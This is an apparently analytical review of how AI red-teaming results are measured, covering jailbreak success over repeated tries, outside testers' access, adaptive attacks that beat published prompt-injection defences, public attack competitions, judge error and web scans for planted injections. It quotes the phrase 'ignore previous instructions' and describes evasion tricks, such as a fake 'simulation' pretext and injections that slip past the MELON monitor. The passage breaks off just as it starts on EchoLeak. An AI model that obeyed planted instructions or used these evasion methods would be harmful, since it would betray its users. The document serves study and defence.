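Let pᵢ be the chance that one try at request i succeeds. If the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in k tries is 1 − (1 − pᵢ)ᵏ. The average of this over all requests is the share of requests that an attacker can expect to get answered within k tries. The table shows three systems with the same success rate on a single try.

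| System | 1 try | 10 tries | 100 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every request works 1% of the time | 1% | 9.6% | 63% |
| A tenth of requests work 10% of the time, the rest never | 1% | 6.5% | 10% |
| 1% of requests always work, the rest never | 1% | 1% | 1% |

A tester who tries each request once can't tell these systems apart. After 100 tries at each request, an attacker gets 63 per cent of the forbidden answers from the first system and 1 per cent from the last. To tell which kind of system they have, testers need to repeat the same requests many times and see whether the successes are spread across all the requests or concentrated in a few.

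Franco's results suggest that requests vary considerably in how likely they are to succeed. TAP had up to three rounds for each request. If every request had the same small chance of working in each round, the successes would be spread almost evenly over the three rounds. But 247 of the 477 successes that Franco counted by round on Fable 5 came in the first. Apparently, some requests succeed quickly while most keep failing. The attacker may instead have used its best ideas first, leaving weaker attempts for later rounds. In either case, applying the formula to the average success rate would overstate what more rounds could achieve.

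Account bans limit how many times an attacker can try, much as detection does in a network intrusion. If each try has a 1 per cent chance of success, and each failure has a 2 per cent chance of getting the account closed, the attacker has only about a one in three chance of succeeding before losing the account. Opening another account takes time and perhaps money.

### How much ability survives a jailbreak

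A jailbreak can get past every safeguard and still produce a poor answer. Many attacks disguise the request in a code or hide it in a complicated story, so the model has to decode the request or follow the story as well as answer the question. Researchers call the resulting loss of ability the jailbreak tax. If the tax were large, developers could treat it as protection.

*Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study done at Anthropic, measured the jailbreak tax. The researchers applied 28 jailbreaks to five Claude models and gave them five multiple-choice tests of scientific knowledge and reasoning, mostly in biology. Many of the jailbreaks came from outside testers in Anthropic's bug bounty programme, and 19 used codes. Because an attacker would try to get the best possible answer, the researchers combined each jailbreak with ten ways of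 asking the question and kept the best score.

Claude Haiku 4.5, the least capable model, lost an average of 33.1 per cent of its normal score when jailbroken. Claude Opus 4.6, at maximum reasoning effort, lost 7.7 per cent. A model that normally got 80 per cent of the questions right would get about 54 per cent after the larger loss and 74 per cent after the smaller one. More capable models were better at decoding disguised questions, which accounts for much of the difference. Opus 4.6 lost only about 2 per cent under the attack that best combined evading Anthropic's classifiers with preserving the model's ability.

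Some of the answers behind FAR.AI's prices may have been wrong, because Timm and colleagues checked whether replies were relevant, specific and detailed enough to act on, but not whether they were accurate. If jailbreaks greatly reduced the ability of leading models, many of those answers might be useless. Zhu and colleagues give reason to doubt that jailbreaks have this effect, although they tested only Claude models and used harmless questions in place of dangerous ones. Most of their 28 jailbreaks also can't get past Anthropic's current classifiers.

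Jailbreaks reduced performance more on tasks that required more reasoning. Averaged across the models, they cut scores by 21.8 per cent on GPQA Diamond, the most reasoning-dependent test, and by 12.0 per cent on WMDP-Bio, the least. In a preliminary experiment with an agent, a smaller set of jailbreaks cut performance by an average of 40 per cent, even though the agent ran on a version of Opus 4.6 trained to be helpful without the usual refusals. A jailbreak may therefore do very little harm to a leading model's answer to a factual question, but could still greatly reduce its performance on a long task.

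## How much access do outside testers get, and why not more?

The developer of a closed model decides what outside testers can reach. In 2024, Casper and colleagues wrote that, as far as the public knew, all external audits of the leading systems had been black-box. Some companies have since let outsiders read internal documents, test unreleased models and even work in their offices. But this access was voluntary, and the companies usually kept some control over what the testers could publish.

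### The argument for deeper access

Casper and colleagues wrote about audits in general, which include red teaming. They argue that black-box tests can't rule out further failures, and that the results depend on the auditor's guesses about which inputs to try. The results also give developers little help with repairs, because they don't show which component let an attack through.

Access to a model's internals can provide evidence about inputs that nobody has tried. Suppose an auditor suspects that a chatbot changes its answers to suit each user's politics. With black-box access, the auditor can only compare the answers that self-declared liberals and conservatives receive. With white-box access, the auditor can train a second program to predict the user's politics from the chatbot's activations. If the second program fails, the chatbot probably isn't using that information. That failure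 is stronger evidence than matching answers, though the second program may have been too weak to detect the information.

Casper and colleagues also want auditors to have "outside-the-box" access, which means documents, code, training data, details of how customers use the system, and the developer's own test results. The developer already has good settings for fine-tuning, which can take weeks or months to find. Auditors can use internal test results to see what the company has covered and look elsewhere. Training data can reveal problems directly, as when outside researchers found child-abuse material in widely used datasets. Records of design decisions show whether the developer took a known risk.

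The most convincing argument for giving outside red teams more access is that a company could easily share a list of the attacks its own team has tried, which could save the outside team days of work. The case for white-box attacks is more mixed. Gradient searches often do worse than written prompts, but altering a model can bring back abilities that prompts miss.

### Why black-box access comes first

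*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* compares four things an auditor might see: the training data, the training procedure, the model's design before training and the finished model. An auditor can't tell from the first three how the finished model behaves, because the same data and procedure can produce models that differ in accuracy, fairness and robustness. The auditor therefore needs at least to query the finished model, which the paper compares to crash-testing a car. Having the weights as well is like being able to inspect every part of the car.

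A black-box test also doesn't depend on how a model works internally, so an auditor can run the same test on several companies' models and repeat it after a redesign. A test of internals may need rewriting each time. Black-box tests are cheaper too and reveal fewer trade secrets.

The paper acknowledges that black-box tests can't reveal a developer's intentions or working practices. For example, Facebook once gave emoji reactions five times as much weight as "likes" when ranking posts. Its own data scientists later found that posts that drew angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation. An early audit of the ranking formula might have made Facebook justify that choice.

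The paper proposes treating an audit as a statistical hypothesis test to decide how much further access an auditor needs. A regulator would set the acceptable error rate and a starting presumption, such as that the system complies with the law. The auditor could then work out what evidence would overturn that presumption and what access would provide it.

This approach works well for measuring how often something happens. To show with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than one attempt in 1,000 succeeds, a tester needs about 3,000 failures in a row, because 0.999^3,000 is about 0.05. But the result applies only to attempts like those the tester made. An attacker looks for the one input that works, and a tester learns little about that input from 3,000 ordinary attempts.

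Neither paper considers black-box access enough for every purpose, so the two disagree less than they seem to. A standard black-box test makes sense for thousands of similar products, such as hiring tools. Designing a deeper test for each model is practical for the handful of very capable ones, where a rare failure could be disastrous.

### What developers risk

The most obvious danger is that someone will steal the weights. In February 2023, Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers, and the full model soon appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) cite this case in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, a study for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank.

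Documents about training methods could help a competitor build a similar model without the weights. Outside testers can also become targets. In 2026, attackers stole an access key from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. The key worked only for public models, and METR believes the attackers reached no sensitive information.

Casper and colleagues suggest that companies also fear auditors might find evidence of poor risk management, which could damage their reputation or expose them to lawsuits. The public has less reason to sympathise with this concern than with worries about theft, because finding such evidence is part of an auditor's job. Deep tests also take up engineers' time, and waiting for the results can delay a release while competitors move ahead.

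One reply to the fear of leaks is that employees already know the same secrets, and competitors regularly try to recruit them. US prosecutors have charged a former Google employee with stealing secrets about the company's AI data centres. Casper and colleagues argue that auditors need not be a greater risk than staff if they are bound by confidentiality agreements and conflict-of-interest rules, as in finance. Still, each extra person with access adds some risk.

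Hurel and colleagues developed a matrix of these risks through workshops and consultations with 39 experts. Google supported the project. The matrix covers only closed models, with a row for each type of access and a column for each type of risk. The rating is high if an attack would be much harder without that access, medium if the access helps considerably, and low if it helps only a little or indirectly. The table below shows five of the eight columns, with a dash where the risk doesn't apply.

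| Access | Theft of the model | Rebuilding it from know-how | Tampering | Jailbreaks | Accidental leaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sending queries | Medium | Low | – | High | Low |
| Reading internals | High | Medium | – | Medium | High |
| Changing internals | Medium | – | High | High | Medium |
| System settings | – | – | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Training data | – | High | Medium | Low | High |
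| Test data and results | – | Medium | Low | Medium | High |
| Connected tools | – | – | – | Medium | – |
| Computing infrastructure | Medium | Low | Medium | Low | Medium |

Hurel and colleagues consider permission to change a model's internals the most dangerous type of access, because an intruder could remove safeguards or plant a hidden trigger for harmful behaviour. But every type carries some risk. Someone who can only send queries can still use the answers to train an imitation of the model, and attackers can use leaked test results to find the original model's weaknesses.

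The ratings describe how much each type of access would help an attacker, not how likely a tester is to leak anything or how much more a tester could do than an ordinary customer. Anyone with an account can already query a commercial chatbot, so giving a tester the same account adds almost no risk of jailbreaks, despite the high rating. Hurel and colleagues call the ratings indicative, and most of their real-world examples don't involve third-party testing. The matrix also doesn't rate how much each type of access would improve a test, so a developer can't use it alone to decide whether the risk is worth taking.

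### Ways to let testers in safely

One option is for testers to examine the model's weights in a secure room on the developer's premises, without taking a copy home. Casper and colleagues compare this to nuclear inspections, for which the International Atomic Energy Agency employs more than 300 experts from about 80 countries. Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, also prefer on-site tests. They think a general inspection system isn't feasible for now, because AI has no comparable international agency and governments may suspect foreign inspectors of spying. Developers can still host testers voluntarily without such an agency.

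Another option is de facto white-box access, where testers work remotely and their calculations run on the developer's servers. In one version, the testers develop their methods on a mock model to which they have full access, then submit the finished test to be run on the real model.

The developer still has to check what the results reveal. Suppose one layer of a model multiplies a list of *d* numbers, x, by a matrix of weights, W. A tester who sees both x and the product Wx for *d* linearly independent inputs can calculate W exactly without downloading it. But sharing a small sample of the weights would probably do little harm. A simple ban on sharing weights can therefore miss serious leaks and block requests that are probably harmless. Casper and colleagues suggest a procedure for settling disputes over individual requests.

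Tlaie and Farrell thought the most promising way to keep a model private during a remote test was a trusted execution environment, a shielded part of a computer that even the machine's operator can't look into. But in March 2025 nobody knew whether it could handle models with billions of weights, and calculating directly on encrypted data was still far from practical for large language models. A simpler tool is a digital fingerprint of the model, which lets testers check that nobody has substituted a different version.

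Developers can also grant permissions in stages. A tester might start with queries, move on to token probabilities and see the weights only if the earlier results justify it. Hurel and colleagues recommend matching access to the task, keeping fine-tuning in an isolated environment, logging sessions and making credentials expire automatically. These measures protect the model, but testers could still reveal a jailbreak they found, so developers and testers also need to agree on how and when to disclose findings.

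### Working inside the company

Outside access to leading models has expanded in steps. Beginning with GPT-4, OpenAI let independent groups test early versions of its models before release. In 2025, METR reviewed a risk report by Anthropic using internal documents, written answers and interviews with key employees. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the participating companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and the models' unedited reasoning traces. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the company had to approve any non-public facts in the public version.

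In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the team's six members received company equipment and workspace. They can use roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessors. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require redactions in narrow categories agreed in advance, such as customer data and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

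The following month, METR published a report from which Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how far AI was speeding up the company's research, so it wasn't a red-team exercise. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, a broader power than the one in the October announcement. It said the removed evidence could help other AI developers move faster. METR still published its main conclusions and a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

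When a British parliamentary committee asked about the redactions, Anthropic declined to provide the full report. Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, White (2026), accepted in *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* that this made METR's work hard for others to verify. Others therefore have to trust METR's checks of Anthropic.

In November 2026, OpenAI made similar agreements with METR and Apollo Research, which evaluate models, and with Transluce and Goodfire, which study how models work internally. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), each group works within an agreed scope and publishes independently. OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays.

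The blogger SE Gyges (2026) questioned whether such arrangements provide real oversight, arguing in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR had too few staff and was too close to the company, and that Anthropic could take away any authority it had. METR itself discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. Anthropic compares the arrangement to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but those examiners have legal authority that METR lacks, and a bank can't dismiss them. METR's main leverage is its freedom to publish, since the public would probably notice if Anthropic ended the arrangement after a critical report.

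### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks to evaluate those models and test them adversarially. A code of practice from July 2025 sets out how. According to Hurel and colleagues, developers that sign it commit to giving independent evaluators "sufficient access, information, time and resources". Where appropriate, this includes access to internal components and to versions without safeguards. The code allows for white-box testing, and could call for it in some cases, but it doesn't define what access is appropriate, so a developer and an evaluator could easily disagree about what it requires.

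American state laws have focused on disclosure. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, protect whistleblowers and report serious incidents within 15 days, as The Paypers explains in *New York RAISE Act* (2026). New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027 for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They will also have to publish frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, but none of these duties in either state includes letting outsiders attack a company's models.

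Illinois goes further with SB 315. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), calls it the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. But a company that must undergo an audit doesn't necessarily have to allow white-box testing, since an auditor could check whether the company had followed its own safety framework without querying the model.

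New York City has required independent bias audits of automated hiring tools since 2023, but *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* points out that the rules leave auditors to decide how to access the algorithm. By contrast, Tlaie and Farrell note that audits of very large online platforms under the EU's Digital Services Act include access to source code and all relevant data. Lawmakers could write a similar requirement for AI models, but none of the provisions described above clearly requires white-box testing.

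## How much does the result depend on who attacks and how hard they try?

Two red teams with the same access to a system can report very different success rates if one runs a list of old attacks and the other spends weeks inventing new ones. Nasr and colleagues, who included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, found a large difference when they studied 12 published defences. Most of the defences had seemed almost unbreakable when their inventors tested them.

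### Twelve defences against stronger attackers

The researchers attacked with gradients, reinforcement learning, search and people, choosing whichever they thought most likely to beat each defence. In the reinforcement-learning attack, a language model had five tries to improve a prompt in each of 32 sessions and was then trained to favour what had scored well. In the search attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro read the target's responses and a second model's scores, then wrote new versions of earlier attempts, eight at a time. The search stopped after 800 queries. In the human attack, more than 500 people competed online for $20,000 in prizes.

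The table gives the highest success rate that the automated attacks reached on any model. Except for Data Sentinel, the rates are shares of goals or test cases, not of attempts.

| Kind of defence | How it should work | Highest success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Extra instructions or markings keep the model on its task | Spotlighting 99%, Prompt Sandwiching 100%, RPO 98% |
| Training | The model learns from examples of attacks | Circuit Breakers 100%, StruQ 100%, MetaSecAlign 96% |
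| Filtering | A separate program screens for attacks | Protect AI 94%, PromptGuard 99%, Model Armor 90%, PIGuard 71% |
| Secret knowledge | The defence runs a check that the attacker doesn't know about | MELON 95%, Data Sentinel over 80% (accuracy on the attacker's task) |

Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching are both meant to stop an agent from obeying instructions hidden in what it reads. Spotlighting marks the trusted text and tells the model to pay special attention to it. Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. In the AgentDojo simulated environment, a fixed attack succeeded against these defences as little as 1 per cent of the time, while adaptive search succeeded more than 95 per cent of the time. One successful injection presented the attacker's task as a step that the agent had to finish before it could help the user, so repeating the user's request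 would do little to stop it.

The size of the contrast depends on the model. The 1 per cent figure comes from Spotlighting on MetaSecAlign, a model whose developers had already trained it to resist injections. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, the fixed attack succeeded 28 per cent of the time with Spotlighting and 30 per cent with no defence. On GPT-5 Mini, the fixed attack never worked, with or without Spotlighting. Adaptive search succeeded on 75 per cent of goals without Spotlighting and 47 per cent with it, so the defence may have helped on that model, which a static test would have missed.

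Knowing how a defence works also helped the attacker. MELON runs the agent a second time on a harmless summarising task and raises an alarm if the agent takes the same action in both runs. With Llama 3.3, a search attack succeeded on 76 per cent of goals when the attacker knew nothing about MELON. When the attacker knew the design, it found injections that took effect only in the first run, and the success rate rose to 95 per cent.

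Nasr and colleagues wanted to know whether the defences could be broken, not how much effort that would take, so they gave the attackers generous budgets. The successful searches were still short, with a median of 13 to 110 queries depending on the model and defence. But the static attack got only one try at each goal, so some of the gap between static and adaptive results comes from repetition alone.

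The rates in the table can't be used to rank the defences, because the researchers followed each defence's original test where they could, and those tests differed. They also tested each defence alone, whereas products usually combine several. Their results for filters running on MetaSecAlign give some idea of how a combination performs. Adding PIGuard cut the success rate of search from 96 to 64 per cent and raised the median number of queries from 37 to 93. It also cut the share of ordinary tasks that the agent completed from 73 to 38 per cent.

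The study left out systems in which the agent plans its actions before it reads any untrusted text. That design would have made injections fail in most of the scenarios, but it suits only a limited range of tasks.

### Why people and text search beat gradients

With image classifiers, by contrast, simple gradient programs broke defences far more reliably than any person could. A program can change every pixel by a tiny amount, so the gradient is a good guide to what will fool the classifier, and nobody could work out thousands of such changes by hand.

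The gradient is a poorer guide for text, because tokens can't change by tiny amounts and a new wording can alter a model's reply unpredictably. People and language models can write a plausible pretext. They can also read a refusal and work out what to change, which is hard to do from a single number. Nasr and colleagues compare this with ordinary computer security, where attackers use automated tools but people still devise most new attacks.

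Their experiments provide little evidence about gradient attacks, however, because they tried one only on RPO. It succeeded 96 per cent of the time, almost as often as reinforcement learning. The case against gradient attacks depends more on other studies, such as the one in which Hofer and colleagues found poor transfer.

In 29 scenarios that both people and a search program attempted, at least one person succeeded in all of them, while the program succeeded in 69 per cent. But this compares a crowd of up to several hundred people with a single run of the program. Only three people tried all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75 per cent, and the other two did worse than the program. Most of the human advantage may therefore have come from having many people with different ideas.

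By July 2026 an automated attacker had done much better than people. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes a model that learned to attack by playing against other models that were learning to resist it. In a copy of a public prompt injection competition, GPT-Red broke GPT-5.1 in 84 per cent of scenarios, compared with 13 per cent for human red teamers. OpenAI doesn't report how many attempts each side made, so some of the gap could come from effort rather than skill. OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6 Sol, which failed on only 0.05 per cent of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections. A different attacker might do better, because GPT-5.6 Sol had trained against this one.

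### Opening the attack to the public

Gray Swan ran the competition that OpenAI copied. The security company pays members of the public to attack AI models on its Arena website. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, analysed the results with staff from AI companies and the UK and US government institutes. The table compares this competition with a larger one that Gray Swan held in spring 2025, described in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025).

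| | Spring 2025 | Late 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | Almost 2,000 | 464 |
| Attempts | About 1.8 million | 271,588 |
| Successful attacks | Over 62,000 | 8,648 |
| Models | 22 | 13 |
| Scenarios | 44 | 41 |
| Prize money | $171,800 | $40,000 |

Participants in the first competition could attack through the chat window or plant instructions in outside content. The second competition allowed only planted instructions, and in nearly every scenario the attack also had to keep the agent's final reply from showing the user that anything was wrong. In one scenario, a marketing email had to make an assistant mark an urgent contract deadline as read and leave it out of the user's summary.

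Participants in the second competition broke every model, but some much more often than others. The success rate per attempt ranged from 0.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro, a seventeenfold difference. The difference in the number of scenarios broken was less than threefold. Of the 37 scenarios that counted towards the results, participants broke Opus 4.5 in 13 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. A company choosing a model would care more about the success rate per attempt if it expects a few careless attacks, and more about the number of scenarios broken if it expects a determined attacker.

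The 2025 figures also depend on the counting method. About 3.4 per cent of all attempts succeeded, but the paper's average success rate is 12.7 per cent because it counts user sessions, which can contain several attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues treat the rule for combining attempts as part of the definition of a success rate.

Neither competition measured how often attacks succeed in everyday use. In the second, participants could see the conversation and knew exactly which action they had to cause, which a real attacker would have to find out. The organisers also asked companies to switch off any extra filters. But participants had to succeed with a single planted text and couldn't build up an attack over several turns.

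The results also depend on who takes part. Dziemian and colleagues found that a few skilled people had a disproportionate influence on the outcome. In the competition that Nasr and colleagues ran, attempts on Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded 9.3 per cent of the time without the PromptGuard filter and 23.8 per cent with it. The filter is unlikely to have helped the attackers, so the two groups of participants probably differed in skill or practice.

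Gray Swan has repeated the injection contest several times. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, lists rounds up to August 2026. In October, Gray Swan opened a new contest with $300,000 in prizes (Kahn, 2026, *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*). Its chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that attacking agents takes more technical skill than attacking chatbots, and that fewer people are now able and willing to do it. The best performer on the original Arena was a lawyer from Melbourne. If success rates fall from one contest to the next, the models may have improved, or the strongest attackers may have stayed away.

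### Which attacks transfer

After the competition, Dziemian and colleagues ran 2,679 of the successful attacks on all the models. The 44 that had broken Claude Opus 4.5, the most robust model, succeeded 44 to 81 per cent of the time on each of the other models. Attacks that had broken Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, never worked on Opus 4.5 and worked only 1 per cent of the time on Claude Sonnet 4.5. In the 2025 competition, attacks on robust models had also transferred best. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which helped with the analysis, reports the same one-way pattern in *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*.

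Dziemian and colleagues suggest that an attack can beat strong safety training only by exploiting a basic weakness in how models follow instructions, and that most models share this weakness. Simpler tricks work only where the training is poor. Some of the transfer between models may also have occurred because participants could adapt attacks that had worked on one model for use on the next. With only 44 attacks from Opus 4.5, a few productive participants could also have shaped the result.

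A red team that develops attacks on a cheap or open model and replays them on a more robust one may miss many of the second model's weaknesses. A team that wants a reusable set of attacks will probably do better to develop them on the most robust model it has access to.

Successful attacks didn't always work a second time, even on the same model. On the Claude and GPT models, at least half worked again. Most attempts in the competition ran only once, so luck affected which ones counted as successes.

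### Thousands of copies of one attack

The number of successful attacks is a poor measure of how many weaknesses a red team has found. Dziemian and colleagues removed only exact duplicates for each model and scenario, so an attack counted as new if a single word changed. They later found 63 nearly identical attacks in which the same person told the model it was in a simulation with a control panel. Versions of this attack worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models.

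Automated attackers can repeat themselves even more. OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* noted that they often reuse known strategies or produce new ones that don't work. In November 2026, He, Wang and colleagues tested in *PIPETTE* whether this matters when developers use the attacks to train a more resistant model.

Researchers ran two published attackers, PISmith and RL-Hammer, against the small model Qwen3-4B on 560 practice tasks. PISmith succeeded on 69 per cent of the tasks and produced 7,132 successful injections, while RL-Hammer succeeded on 33 per cent and produced 4,282. The researchers then used reinforcement learning to train one copy of the model on each set of injections, and tested both copies on 40 new tasks with three attacks not used in training. The strongest of these attacks hijacked the copy trained on PISmith's larger set in 47.5 per cent of tasks, compared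 with 27.5 per cent for the other copy.

The larger collection also gave the weaker defence in two of the three other set-ups, which used a different model or training method, but only by one or two tasks out of 40. Even the largest gap, 19 tasks against 11, could be partly due to chance. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, adds that the researchers chose the 40 tasks because simple attacks had already succeeded on them against the unprotected model, so the rates are for known weak spots. The experiment also compared two trained models with each other, so it doesn't show that training on PISmith's attacks made the model weaker than it was before.

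He and colleagues think PISmith had mostly applied the same few strategies to more tasks, such as claiming that the user's task is already finished. PISmith and RL-Hammer both had rules that rewarded variety, but the rules measured differences in wording, and RL-Hammer could satisfy its rule by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text.

To check this explanation, the researchers had a language model describe the strategy behind each injection and kept a running list of the distinct ones. They scored from 0 to 1 how well the list explained a separate set of attacks. If an attacker kept finding new strategies that other attackers also use, the score should keep rising. For Qwen3-4B, RL-Hammer's score levelled off near 0.20, and PISmith's stopped improving after the first two of nine intervals. An attacker given extra reward for new strategies reached about 0.60. These scores support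 the explanation, although they depend on one model's grading and one set of attacks.

Other teams measure attack variety differently. *AutoPI* (2026) describes one method that tries to find an attack for every combination of risk and style, and another that counts distinct combinations of consequence, method and environment. Reporting such a count alongside the number of successful attacks would help readers tell a wide search from a repetitive one.

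### When the judge makes more mistakes than the model

A low success rate is especially sensitive to errors by the judge. Let α be the share of failed attacks that the judge wrongly counts as successes, and β the share of real successes that it misses. The reported rate is then

reported rate = (1 − β) × true rate + α × (1 − true rate)

*ATTCK-R* (2026), a paper on automated jailbreaks, gives realistic values for α and β. Its judge wrongly flagged 15 of 157 harmless replies (α of about 9.6 per cent) and missed 18 of 122 harmful ones (β of about 14.8 per cent). The table shows the results such a judge would produce.

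| True success rate | Reported success rate | Share of reported successes that are false |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 9.6% | 100% |
| 1% | 10.4% | 92% |
| 10% | 17.2% | 50% |
| 50% | 47.4% | 10% |
| 90% | 77.6% | 1% |

The judge's errors have little effect on the measured success rate when half of all attacks work, but they inflate it tenfold when one in a hundred works. They also hide differences between robust models. If attacks truly succeed 0.5 per cent of the time on one model and 5 per cent on another, the measured rates would be about 10 and 13 per cent. The late-2025 competition could measure a rate as low as 0.5 per cent because, in 39 of its 41 scenarios, a program checked whether the agent had taken the forbidden action.

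Testers who know α and β can reverse the calculation. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives a formula that amounts to

true rate = (reported rate − α) / (1 − α − β)

Testers have to estimate α and β from a limited number of human labels. With only 157 harmless replies, the true value of α could plausibly be anywhere from 5 to 14 per cent, so a reported rate of 10.4 per cent would be consistent with a true rate of zero or of nearly 7 per cent. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that if the judge makes different numbers of mistakes on each model, applying one correction to all the models can bias the comparison.

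Some judges are much less accurate than the one in *ATTCK-R*. In *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, Gao (2026) compared four automated judges with human labels on 596 replies. People had rated about 45 per cent of the replies harmful. Gao's error rates imply that a classifier built to detect harmful replies would report an attack success rate of about 53 per cent, while three general-purpose models would report 36, 8 and 3 per cent. Adding a sentence of refusal before a harmful reply changed 39 to 88 per cent of the general-purpose models' correct verdicts. These three models were small and Gao didn't tune their instructions, so larger models with tuned instructions may be more accurate.

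*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) examined Best-of-N, an attack that sends up to 10,000 slightly altered copies of a request and counts as successful if the judge flags just one reply. This gives the judge even more chances to err than a long conversation does. In one comparison of several attacks, Best-of-N had the highest reported success rate but the lowest after the researchers corrected for the judge's false alarms. They recommend collecting several flagged replies for each request instead of stopping at the first, so that one wrong verdict is less likely to count as a successful attack.

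## What do real attackers do to AI systems?

Evidence about real attacks comes from three sources, and each reveals different attackers. Searches of the web find instructions planted on public pages for AI systems to read. Security researchers break into live products to show what is possible. AI companies publish reports on customers they have caught misusing their models. Someone who sent an email containing malicious instructions to a single company might not show up in any of these sources.

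### Instructions planted on web pages

Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched 1.2 billion web addresses from the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. They looked for 3,963 phrases such as "ignore previous instructions", then checked the matches to exclude tutorials and articles about prompt injection. They confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages per million. They found about 3,300 more using two search engines for internet-connected machines, for a total of 15,387.

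Most of these injections were copies of each other. The researchers sorted them by wording into 363 templates, 54 of which accounted for 95 per cent of the injections. The most common template was a command for the AI system to ignore its instructions and return random numbers. Site owners had written about 81 per cent of the injections in the archive. Most of the rest were in material people posted on someone else's platform, such as job adverts.

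The table shows what the injections seemed intended to do. Some had more than one aim, so the numbers add up to more than the total.

| Apparent aim | Injections |
|---|---|
| Disrupt the AI system, mostly by making it produce nonsense | 8,894 |
| Stop it from reusing personal or copyrighted material | 4,093 |
| Find out whether a visitor is an AI system | 3,096 |
| Replace its task, for no clear purpose | 2,632 |
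| Promote a product, source or person | 1,521 |
| Steal data | 13 |

Khodayari and colleagues classify disruption as offensive, but a site owner who feeds nonsense to a program that copies the site may only be protecting their work. Others may have been joking, such as those who left instructions to tell a story about a unicorn. The number of malicious injections therefore depends on how one interprets the owners' motives. Attempts to steal data were rare under any interpretation, at fewer than one in a thousand.

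About 70 per cent of the injections were in parts of a page that browsers never display, such as code comments or the headers a server sends with the page. Others used tiny or colourless text. In all, about 87 per cent would have been invisible to human visitors. Of the affected pages that the Internet Archive had also saved a year earlier, about two-thirds already contained an injection.

The researchers tested 100 of the instructions by asking 13 models to summarise the pages they came from, with each page in four formats. The models obeyed the injection in 81 of the 5,200 tests, or 1.6 per cent. The highest rate for any group of models was 8 per cent, for small models that received the page as plain text. Plain text lacks the formatting clues that a sentence was hidden from human readers. Closed commercial models obeyed in 0.6 per cent of tests. In six cases, a model warned about the injection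 but still obeyed it.

These tests covered only summaries, so they don't show how often an agent that can send email or spend money would obey. The plain-text figure may also be too low, because stripping a page down to its text discards the server's headers, so the model never saw any instructions in them.

Google published its own scan of Common Crawl in April 2026. Its researchers also started from known phrases, then had Gemini sort the matches and people review the results. They found pranks, requests that AI summaries include extra context, and attempts by businesses to get assistants to recommend them. One site sent AI visitors to a page that never finished loading. The few attempts to steal data or delete files were crude, and many looked like experiments. Hardly anyone had copied the more advanced attacks that security researchers published in 2025.

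Google also repeated the scan on several editions of the archive and found that malicious cases rose by 32 per cent between November 2025 and February 2026. It didn't say how many cases there were, so the absolute increase could be small.

The security company Forcepoint searched the web at around the same time and found clearer signs of crime, according to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*. One page contained the full details of a PayPal payment, with step-by-step instructions for any agent able to make it. Another was meant to direct payments to a donation link. Forcepoint found the same templates on several sites, which it took as a sign of organised tools. Neither company found a sophisticated, coordinated campaign.

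### What keyword searches miss

A search for known phrases finds only attacks that use those phrases. Khodayari and colleagues acknowledge that their search could miss instructions in other languages, in disguised text or in images. A malicious site could also show its injection only to AI agents and show the archive's crawler an ordinary page. Common Crawl leaves out most social media and anything that requires a login, and no web archive contains private email.

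Some injections don't contain any suspicious wording. *The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an email asking for "the IPO details", meaning a company's plans to sell shares to the public. The email may be an ordinary request if a colleague sent it, but it could be an attack if a stranger did. To tell the difference, a search would need information about who sent the message and what the recipient had asked the assistant to do.

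The counts are therefore minimums. The attacks may also look unsophisticated partly because of the method, since careful attackers have good reason to avoid the best-known phrases. This problem affects Google's 32 per cent rise less because the company used the same method each time, but the figure still covers only attacks that the method can detect.

### Researchers' attacks on live products

Researchers have demonstrated much more careful attacks than the web scans found. EchoLeak, which the security company Aim Security disclosed in June 2025, worked against Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant that can read a company's email and files. It went like this:

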